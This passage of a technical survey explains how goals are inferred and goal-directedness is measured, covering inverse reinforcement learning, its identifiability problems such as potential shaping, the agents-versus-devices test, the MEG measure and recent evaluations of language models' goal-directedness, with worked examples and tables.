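In her 2020 list, Kosoy also asks how hard it is to compute g, given either a policy's program or only the ability to test its behaviour, and how hard it is to construct a policy with a given g. She doesn't answer either question. A single example can't establish a lower or an upper bound on a score. To show that the score is at least g, one must find a goal for which every policy with complexity below g does worse. To show that it is less than g, one must find, for every possible goal, a policy with complexity below g that does at least as well. The list also includes a conjecture about whether highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals.

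The 2023 article restates the rarity and hierarchy problems for ADAM and leaves both open. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentions an article by Ali Cataltepe, whom she mentored, that offers what she calls a "rather elegant method" of accounting for time complexity. She also reports preliminary results on finding frugal languages for describing hypotheses, but considers that problem "still very much open". The resource cost from 2020 remains her most explicit proposal for penalizing an agent's computation, but it does not specify how large the penalties should be.

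## Inverse reinforcement learning and what it leaves undetermined

Unlike Kosoy's scores, inverse reinforcement learning uses a model of how systems with a given goal behave. The observer assumes a rule by which rewards lead to actions, then looks for rewards that would have led to the observed actions.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. In the 1970s, economists studied similar questions about inferring utility functions from people's choices. Russell stated the machine-learning version in 1998, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

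### States and values

Most of this work uses a *Markov decision process*, an environment in which the probability T(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a. Rewards also depend only on the current state, or on the state and the action. Such reward functions can express fewer preferences than utility functions on whole histories. For example, if the states are rooms, no reward function can express the wish to visit every room exactly once.

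The *value* V(s) of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The methods below assume the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it doesn't, the observer mistakes its beliefs for preferences, as someone watching the coin player who guesses 2 might.

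### Ng and Russell's flawless agent

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem. The algorithms assume that the agent's policy is optimal, so in every state the action it takes has a Q-value at least as high as any other. The reward R(s) depends only on the state, so it cancels out when actions are compared, leaving only the expected values of the next states.

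Those values depend on the rewards in a simple way. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a the table when it always takes action a. Then V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Suppose a mouse can stay where it is or cross between a cellar and a larder. It always crosses from the cellar to the larder and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, the larder's value is 10 times its reward, L. The cellar's value is its own reward, C, plus 9L. Being in the larder is at least as good as being in the cellar if 10L ≥ C + 9L, which simplifies to L ≥ C. So the observer learns only that the larder's reward is at least as high as the cellar's. Rewards of 1 for the larder and 0 for the cellar fit the mouse's behaviour, but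 so do 1 and 0.99, or 0 for both.

Ng and Russell choose the candidate reward function that makes the agent's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) presents this rule as adding up, over all states, the gap in value between the chosen action and the next best one, then subtracting a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. If the mouse's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is 2(L − C) − λ(L + C). For any λ below 2, the inferred reward is 1 for the larder and 0 for the cellar. Above 2, it is 0 for both, which means the mouse has no preference. The mouse's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the λ used in the selection rule.

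An observer who assumes optimality also can't treat any choice as a mistake. The walker who turns right at every fork except the fourth is an example. If rewards depend only on the direction, the single left turn rules out every reward function that prefers right, and the observer has to conclude that the walker doesn't care which way to turn.

### Mistakes that are rarer when they cost more

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes by making the choice of action random. In their model, the probability that an agent with reward function R takes action a in state s is

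P(a | s, R) = e^(β·Q\*(s, a)) / Σ e^(β·Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and Q\* is the Q-value under the best possible policy for R. The parameter β represents how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an agent that never errs. The odds between two actions are e raised to β times the difference in their Q-values, so an expensive mistake is much rarer than a cheap one, and two equally expensive mistakes are equally likely. This is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality.

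The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that function, and normalises the results to get a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward rather than explore, and that its policy doesn't change over time. Neither assumption holds for a mouse that is still learning its way around a maze.

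The observer now states any assumptions about plausible rewards in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, one concentrated around zero if most states probably have little or no reward, and one with peaks at both extremes if the agent probably has a few goal states. They prove that when the agent's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under one of the priors concentrated around zero. Using the penalty λ therefore amounts to assuming that most rewards are small.

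Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for all but the smallest problems. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes an algorithm that walks at random through the space of reward functions, accepting each step with a probability that depends on how the posterior changes, and averages the points it visits. This average is also the right reward function to act on, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so the policy that is best on average over the posterior is also best for the average reward function. But the average can be a misleading description of what the agent wants. If a mouse is equally likely to be after cheese or a way out, the average reward function describes a mouse that moderately wants both, which the observer may consider improbable.

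They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of simulated agent had not quite finished learning, and another planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method recovered the true rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's method did. Neither agent's errors followed the exponential formula, so the result is some evidence that the method can work even when its model of the agent is not exactly right. But the errors were mild, because the planning horizon was only slightly too short and the learner had come reasonably close to the best policy.

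### Probabilities for whole routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models how taxi drivers choose routes. It describes each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f(ζ), and the task is to find the weights θ.

They first require that the model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Many distributions over routes meet this condition, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is as noncommittal as possible about everything else. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same place, this is

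P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and better routes are exponentially more probable. The algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction. If the drivers average 12 motorway miles and the model's routes average 9, it raises the weight on motorway miles, and it stops when all the averages agree.

Ziebart and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's assigns them to the choice at each junction. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch of road, a driver who chooses noisily at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. In Ziebart and colleagues' model, each route has a probability of one third. They consider the junction model's result undesirable because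 choosing junction by junction can make the best policy less probable than a worse one with fewer branches.

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips. On the rest, its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The learned weights are useful for predicting routes, but they may not be the drivers' preferences, because other weights could predict the same routes.

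The formula doesn't work well when actions have random results, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies a path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the random events along it. They justify this by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's weight is 0.01·e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, while the certain reward's is e, or about 2.7. Because the model treats good luck as something the agent can choose, it predicts that the agent will gamble about 99% of the time, although the gamble is worth only 0.1 on average.

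*Maximum causal entropy* avoids this by having the agent choose only its actions. The agent maximises its expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so it has a mild taste for variety. Its policy is

π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ ln Σ e^(Q(s, b)/λ).

Here 1/λ corresponds to β. With λ = 1, the agent takes the gamble 29% of the time. The formula resembles Ramachandran and Amir's, but their Q-values assume that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the Q-values here account for the randomness of its later choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this formulation the most popular at the time.

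### Nine right turns out of ten

Noisy rationality is easy to apply to the walker, because a turn has no effect on the later forks. If a right turn is worth 1 and a left turn 0, the Q-values of the two turns differ by 1 at every fork, and the probability of turning right is p = e^β/(e^β + 1). The likelihood of a particular record with nine right turns and one left turn is p^9(1 − p).

| β | Probability of a right turn | Likelihood of the record |
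|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.0160 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.0387 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0063 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 |

The best fit makes the probability of turning right equal to the observed 90%. The odds are then 9 to 1, so β = ln 9, or about 2.2. This makes the record about 40 times as likely as if the walker had tossed a coin at each fork. Ninety right turns out of a hundred would give the same β, but the record would be about 10¹⁶ times as likely as under coin tosses. For ten right turns out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so there is no best finite value.

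A Bayesian observer compares reward functions at a given β. Suppose β is 1 and the observer starts with equal probabilities that the walker likes right turns, likes left turns by the same amount, or doesn't care. After the ten turns, the probabilities are about 94% for liking right turns, 6% for not caring and 0.03% for liking left turns.

The record determines only the product of β and the difference in reward. If a right turn is worth 2, β = 1.1 fits equally well. The observer also has to assume that β is positive. Suppose a *left* turn is worth 1, a right turn 0, and β is −2.2, so the walker tends to choose the turn it likes less. The odds of turning right are still 9 to 1, and the likelihood is still 0.0387. A longer record can't separate these two explanations, because they give the same probability to every possible record. Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this from the sign of β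 to any possible relation between rewards and actions.

Even if β is positive and its value known, several kinds of ambiguity about the reward function remain.

### Constants and scale

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity between two reward functions *representational* if both lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. They prove that, when histories never end, such reward functions differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor. Rescaling each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 therefore removes this ambiguity. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1.

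A constant reward function gives every state the same reward, which makes every policy optimal. So even if an agent always acts optimally, no number of experiments can rule out that it is indifferent. Nor can any algorithm reliably recognise indifference, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly as if it had a goal. Amin and Singh therefore accept any answer from an algorithm when the agent is indifferent.

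Noise in the agent's choices removes some of these problems. A noisily rational agent with a constant reward function chooses uniformly at random, so nine right turns out of ten are evidence that it isn't indifferent. If the observer knows β, they can also measure the scale of the rewards, since doubling the reward for a right turn would change the odds from 9:1 to 81:1. Occasional mistakes therefore reveal how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, which error-free choices would not, provided the observer is right about how the mistakes arise.

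### Potential shaping

A more troublesome ambiguity concerns when the agent is rewarded. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for a state where everything ends. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any history, the transformation adds each state's number, Φ, on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's choices can't affect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the transformation to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

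Suppose a walker is three steps from home and can step forward, wait or step back. The reward is 10 for arriving home and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. From farthest to nearest, the three positions have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. If we use these values as Φ, every forward step has a shaped reward of 0, including the last one, where it is 10 + 0 − 10. Waiting has a shaped reward between −1 and −0.81, and stepping back from the middle position has a shaped reward of 0.9 · 8.1 − 9, or −1.71. The walker goes straight home under both sets of rewards, but with the original rewards it wants to get home, while with the shaped rewards it gets nothing from being home and only dislikes waiting and turning back.

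Noise in the walkers' choices doesn't help distinguish their reward functions. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the differences between actions, and therefore the odds of choosing one over another, stay the same. The two walkers would make the same mistakes equally often.

The two explanations predict different behaviour if the environment changes and the observer has attached the rewards to actions. Suppose the way forward from the middle position is now blocked, and the action "back" now leads one step closer to home. The walker who wants to get home takes that action, since it has a value of 9. The walker who dislikes the action "back" would lose 1.71 by taking it, so it keeps pushing against the obstacle for ever. Cao and colleagues justify the search for the true reward function with a similar warning from the economist Robert Lucas, that patterns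 in people's decisions change when the conditions they face change.

Cao and colleagues determine exactly how much freedom an observer has. For a known policy π of an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, they prove that one can pick any function v on the states and find exactly one reward function that produces π and has v as its values:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′).

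With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for the value of each state, and the observer can choose these values freely.

Setting all of them to zero gives f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s), so an action's reward depends only on how often the agent takes it in that state, and the agent never has a reason to look ahead. This reward function is the noisy counterpart of a contrived utility function, and it exists for every policy that gives each action some probability. With λ = 1, the walker who turns right nine times out of ten gets a reward of −0.105 for a right turn and −2.303 for a left turn. The same construction would describe the walker going home as acting from habit rather than following a plan.

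### Unvisited states and unequal luck

An observer usually has only a record of what the agent did, which gives no information about the reward in states the agent can't reach. For example, the mouse could assign any reward to a room with no door. If the mouse could enter a room but doesn't, the reward there must be too low to make the trip worthwhile, but the observer can't tell how low.

An agent's choices also can't show how its rewards depend on luck. A gambler who gets 2 for winning a fair coin toss and 0 for losing has the same expected reward as one who gets 1 either way, so both accept the same bets. If the coin were biased towards losing, only the second gambler would keep playing. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution*, after their symbol for the next state, for changing the rewards of different outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. The term also covers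 changes to the rewards for transitions that never happen, which the observer may set to any value.

### Watching the same agent under different conditions

Amin and Singh call ambiguity *experimental* if further observation can remove it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. An observer can distinguish these cases by moving the walls and watching where the agent goes. If the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer also learns something about how much the agent values y.

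They then imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead from any state to any other. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can test many states at once, so with 100 states and an accuracy of about a thousandth, this takes 24 experiments (7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 10 to adjust the odds).

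Psychologists don't have such control over a mouse, so Amin and Singh also simulate an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, their best estimate using Ng and Russell's selection rule was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. They report that the experimenter does better by observing the agent in several mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The simulated agent always acts optimally and its rewards never change.

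Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisy agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the rewards up to an added constant, provided these differ in the right way. In the example of the walker going home, it would help to see how the same walker behaves when only the next step matters. Two steps from home, a walker who only wants to get there would then have no preference between the three actions, while one who dislikes waiting and turning back would still step forward.

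*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the proviso rules out cases where a different shaping in each environment leads to the same rewards. The condition amounts to one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns for each state, so it usually holds if the agent's actions have varied effects. It fails for the walker with ten forks, whose turns don't affect which fork comes next, so we can't find out whether the walker enjoys the scenery at the seventh fork by varying the discount factor.

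If the reward function doesn't change over time, a known deadline can serve the same purpose, because an agent behaves differently as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that can stay put at its starting point and reach every state within d steps, and whose actions each have only one possible result. A horizon of d + 1 steps is then enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if the observer knows the agent's policy at each step and what it receives at the end. The rewards may remain undetermined if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, such as home at night and elsewhere by day. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to every reward in one group and subtracting 1 from every reward in the other changes none of the agent's choices.

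These theorems assume that the observer knows the discount factors, the amount of noise and the exact probability of every action. In practice, the observer has to estimate all of these. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations are close to having more than one solution, as they would be for two very similar environments, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. It may also be hard to find two people, or one person at two times, who differ in patience but have exactly the same tastes.

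### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues argue that an observer often doesn't need to know the exact reward function. They treat a source of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see, such as a policy. An application is another function that takes a reward function and returns what the observer wants, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result in the application. They also show that if Q-values don't determine enough about the reward function for an application, neither does anything calculated from them, including the agent's policy.

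Applied to the ambiguities above, this test gives different answers for a familiar environment and a changed one.

| What the observer doesn't know | Planning in the same environment | Planning after the environment changes |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to all rewards | harmless | harmless if histories never end |
| The scale of the rewards | harmless | harmless |
| Potential shaping, with rewards attached to actions | harmless | can mislead |
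| How rewards depend on luck | harmless | can mislead if the odds change |
| Rewards in unreachable states | harmless | can mislead if the states become reachable |

The scale of the rewards matters for other purposes, such as acting for two people at once. If one person's rewards are multiplied by ten, the plan that maximises the sum of both people's rewards will favour that person.

Imitation requires even less. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert by the expert's own reward function, although it may never identify that function. Ziebart and colleagues also rely on the fact that if a driver's rewards are a weighted sum of the listed features, any model whose routes have the same average features earns the same average reward, whatever the weights. But this only guarantees that the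 model does as well as the driver. Helping a driver get home by a newly opened road requires the reward function itself.

Other kinds of data can remove an ambiguity that actions leave open. Skalse and colleagues also consider people's comparisons between histories. If the histories are infinite and start in the same state, potential shaping adds the same amount to each, so the comparisons can't reveal it. If they are short pieces with different endings, shaping adds a different amount to each, because the amount depends on Φ of the last state. Suppose a person says how much better it is to have got within one step of home than to have stayed three steps away, with nothing happening afterwards. This gives the observer information that watching the person walk home can't provide.

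## Other measures of goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed system has a reward function, so it would infer one even from the path of a falling stone. To decide whether a system has a goal at all, an observer has to compare the goal-based explanation with an alternative. Kosoy compares the system with randomly drawn policies. For comparison, other researchers have used a mechanical description of the system, a uniform guess about its next action, or the best performance its abilities allow.

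### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to two kinds of description of a system, adapted from Dennett. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if it is cold, switch on the heating". An *agent* description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system pursues it fairly well.

Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a goal does, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short to state. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description.

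The probability that a system is an agent, given a record of what it observed and did, is

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_device is the average probability that devices give to the recorded actions, with each device weighted by its prior probability. M_agent is the same average over goals. The formula assumes that the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely.

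Calculating M_agent requires a model of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. A serious mistake is therefore as likely as a harmless one, whereas noisy rationality makes worse mistakes less likely. Since the observer doesn't know ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1.

For their tests, they steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent knew the map and wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table converts their results to bits of log loss, so a lower number means a better explanation.

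| Movement | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 29.0 | 65.7 | device |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | agent |
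| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | device (92%) |

The 66-step journey counts as an agent's despite the detour, because a device's simple reactions explain it even less well than the agent model does. The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only when the agent model allowed for changes of goal. Without them, the agent model's loss was 132.9 bits, and the device model explained the movement better.

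The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two explanations. Guessing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 gives a loss of exactly 200 bits, which is lower than the loss of either explanation. The 92% means only that the device explanation is slightly less bad than the other. The test with the walls has a similar weakness. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but their four candidate goals were all balloons, so the calculation did not include wall avoidance.

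### How much depends on the priors

The walker with ten forks shows how the priors can decide the result. The walker observes nothing, so we can treat a device as always facing the same situation, with an unknown probability of turning right that the observer averages over. A record of nine right turns and one left turn then has an average probability of 9! · 1!/11!, or 1/110. For an agent that likes right turns, averaging over ε gives the same integral, so the result is also 1/110. The probability that the walker is an agent is therefore exactly 50%, as it would be for any other record of any length.

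The agent that likes left turns also gets 1/110, because ε may be as high as 0.9. If the observer rules out error rates above one half, liking right turns becomes about 170 times as probable as liking left turns. But the average over the two goals is still 1/110, so the probability of agency stays at 50%, and the observer has learned which goal the walker would probably have if it were an agent without learning whether it is one.

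For a general version, Orseau and colleagues consider weighting all computable devices by simplicity. They expect the prior's influence to vanish quickly as the record grows. This holds for predictions, because one hypothesis eventually predicts much better than its rivals. But the prior can still affect whether the system is judged to be an agent, since an agent and a device can predict exactly the same actions.

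The simplicity prior always contains a device that behaves like the agent, because a program that searches for the best way to reach a goal is longer than the goal's description by only a constant c. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed about 2^c, and c depends on the reference machine. Conversely, any deterministic device can be described as an agent with a contrived utility function, which also lengthens the description by a roughly constant amount.

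Penalizing devices for computing time removes the first limit, but it gives the agent explanation an unfair advantage. Its formula assumes the agent acts well but doesn't penalize the planning this takes, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description. Factors other than two would shift the balance differently, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which to use. They accept that the answer is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

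### Predicting better than a uniform guess

*Maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, uses a uniform guess in place of the device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* introduces it as a measure of how well the hypothesis that a system optimises U predicts what the system does. The hypothesis has to say how a system that optimises U imperfectly would behave. For each level of expected utility that is possible, the measure uses the most random policy that reaches this level. In a Markov decision process, these are the noisily rational policies π_β from maximum causal entropy, one for each value of β. The score of a policy π is

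MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over all decisions, a is the action the system takes in state s, n is the number of actions available, and E averages over the histories that π produces. The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are converted to bits here.

Suppose a mouse smells whether cheese lies to the left or the right, and goes to the correct side 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for finding the cheese and −1 otherwise. With the best-fitting β, ln 2, the model also gives the correct side a probability of 80%. Its predictions are 0.28 bits better per decision than a coin toss. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit.

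Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the measure's score, because β adjusts. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that never errs would score 0.82 bits, or 0.97 if we doubled all the utilities. The score is always between 0, for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, for a policy that is the only optimal one. The score is also 0 for any utility function whose value the system can't affect.

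### Why nine right turns give 5.31 bits

With β = 2.2, the record of nine right turns out of ten is about 40 times as probable under the noisily rational model as under a uniform guess. The score is log₂ of this ratio, 5.31 bits.

The agency score is 6.54 bits because it counts the 11 routes with at least nine right turns. A model that divided its probability equally among these routes would give the walker's route a probability of 1/11, or 0.0909, and would also gain 6.54 bits. The noisily rational model gives a probability of 0.35 to the perfect route and 0.26 to routes with eight or fewer right turns, which leaves less for the route the walker took. A walker who turns right every time scores 10 bits on both measures, since the model then puts all its probability on the perfect route.

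The two measures differ more for a walker who turns right once and left nine times. The agency score for liking right turns is 0.001 bits, but MEG is again 5.31, because β can be negative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats the worst and best possible policies as equally goal-directed, since neither is likely to arise by accident. It suggests making the score negative for policies that do worse than a random one. Goal inference needs this correction, because without it a mouse that flees from cheese scores as high for wanting cheese as a mouse that eats it.

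MEG also avoids the absurdly high agency score of 2,046 bits that the thermostat gets under a uniform baseline. It averages over the histories that the thermostat actually produces, which contain ten decisions with one correct response each, so the score is 10 bits.

### Unknown utility functions

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score over a class of candidate functions. The class can be every utility function that depends only on chosen *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. In that example there are effectively three utility functions, since the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it or not care.

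The class of utility functions matters because MEG has no penalty for complexity. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, because a contrived utility function can reward exactly the actions the policy takes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* prevents this by leaving the actions out of the target variables, and therefore advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

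This only partly solves the problem. Suppose the target variable is the walker's total number of right turns, and the utility function can be any function of this total. The utility function "exactly nine right turns" gives each of the ten routes with that total a probability of 1/10, and it scores 6.68 bits. "As many right turns as possible" scores only 5.31 bits, so the search returns the narrower goal, under which the left turn is intended. A complexity penalty could reverse this if "exactly nine" took at least 1.4 bits more to describe.

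The paper also shows that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. For example, if the mouse's final position alone determines whether it eats, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards the position as towards the cheese. This helps an observer detect goal-directedness, since what the system does on the way to a distant goal is already evidence of that goal. But it makes the goal harder to identify, because the means always score at least as high as the end.

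### The algorithm and its test on a cliff

The algorithm starts with a guess for β, calculates the noisily rational policy by working backwards from the last decision, and compares its expected utility with that of the observed system. With β = 1, the policy for the walker makes 7.3 right turns on average. The walker made nine, so the algorithm raises β until the average is also nine, at β = 2.2. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as a function of β, so this procedure always finds the best value. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the parameters of a neural network that represents it. This search can get stuck at a local optimum, so its result is only a lower bound on the system's goal-directedness.

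*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests both versions on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. One experiment uses optimal agents and goal regions of one to four squares. The other uses agents that act at random with a fixed probability.

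| Agent | MEG for the environment's reward (bits) | MEG for the best utility function found (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 24.2 | 48.5 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 27.3 | 51.1 |
| Random 10% of the time | 3.5 | 37.7 |
| Random 40% of the time | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.1 |

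A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a purpose. The score for the best utility function stays high because the agents always head for the nearest part of the region, as if only those squares were rewarded. In the first row, the search found a worse explanation than the true reward, so the search can miss the best one.

For goal inference, the row with 10% random actions is the most worrying. This agent usually took the best action for the environment's reward, yet the reward scored only 3.5 bits, while some other utility function scored 37.7. An observer who picked the highest-scoring goal would have been wrong. A likely reason is that noisily rational agents seldom make serious mistakes, while this agent's random actions were as likely to take it towards the cliff as in any other direction. The behaviour then fits the model only if the agent doesn't mind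 falling.

The measure also requires the observer to run other policies in the environment, so a recording of the system isn't enough. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first step and then spend their time in different places.

### Missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy is equally good, so the mouse's MEG is 0, the same as that of a mouse that wanders at random. They point out that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. An observer can avoid that mistaken conclusion by also testing the mouse in grids with cheese.

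Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. An observer can add conditions to each of these goals without limit. Experiments such as swapping the cheese can distinguish between some of the goals, but only if the observer has already thought of them.

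Rajcic and Søgaard also object to treating the environment as something that doesn't respond to the agent's reasoning. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may run the wrong way as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing. Calculating the best strategies in such games quickly becomes impractical. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This is close to how MEG scores are meant to be read, since MEG is based on Dennett's idea of ascribing goals where they help with prediction.

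### Tests on language models

A low MEG can mean that a system doesn't pursue a goal or that it isn't able to. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. Their score is the model's average performance minus that of a random policy, divided by the same difference for a policy that makes full use of the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than the random policy.

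In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can measure the blocks as often as it likes with a noisy instrument. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and from its errors they simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully every time. Suppose random pairs of blocks give 15 cm on average, the simulation gives 18 cm and the model's towers average 17 cm. The score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

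They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. The models often took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies. It can't be used to infer a goal, because the task sets the goal and the method assumes the observer already knows it.

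*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the moves the language model GPT-OSS-20B made when finding its way through grids with the best possible moves. Accuracy fell as the grids became larger and had more walls, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When the grid contained a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

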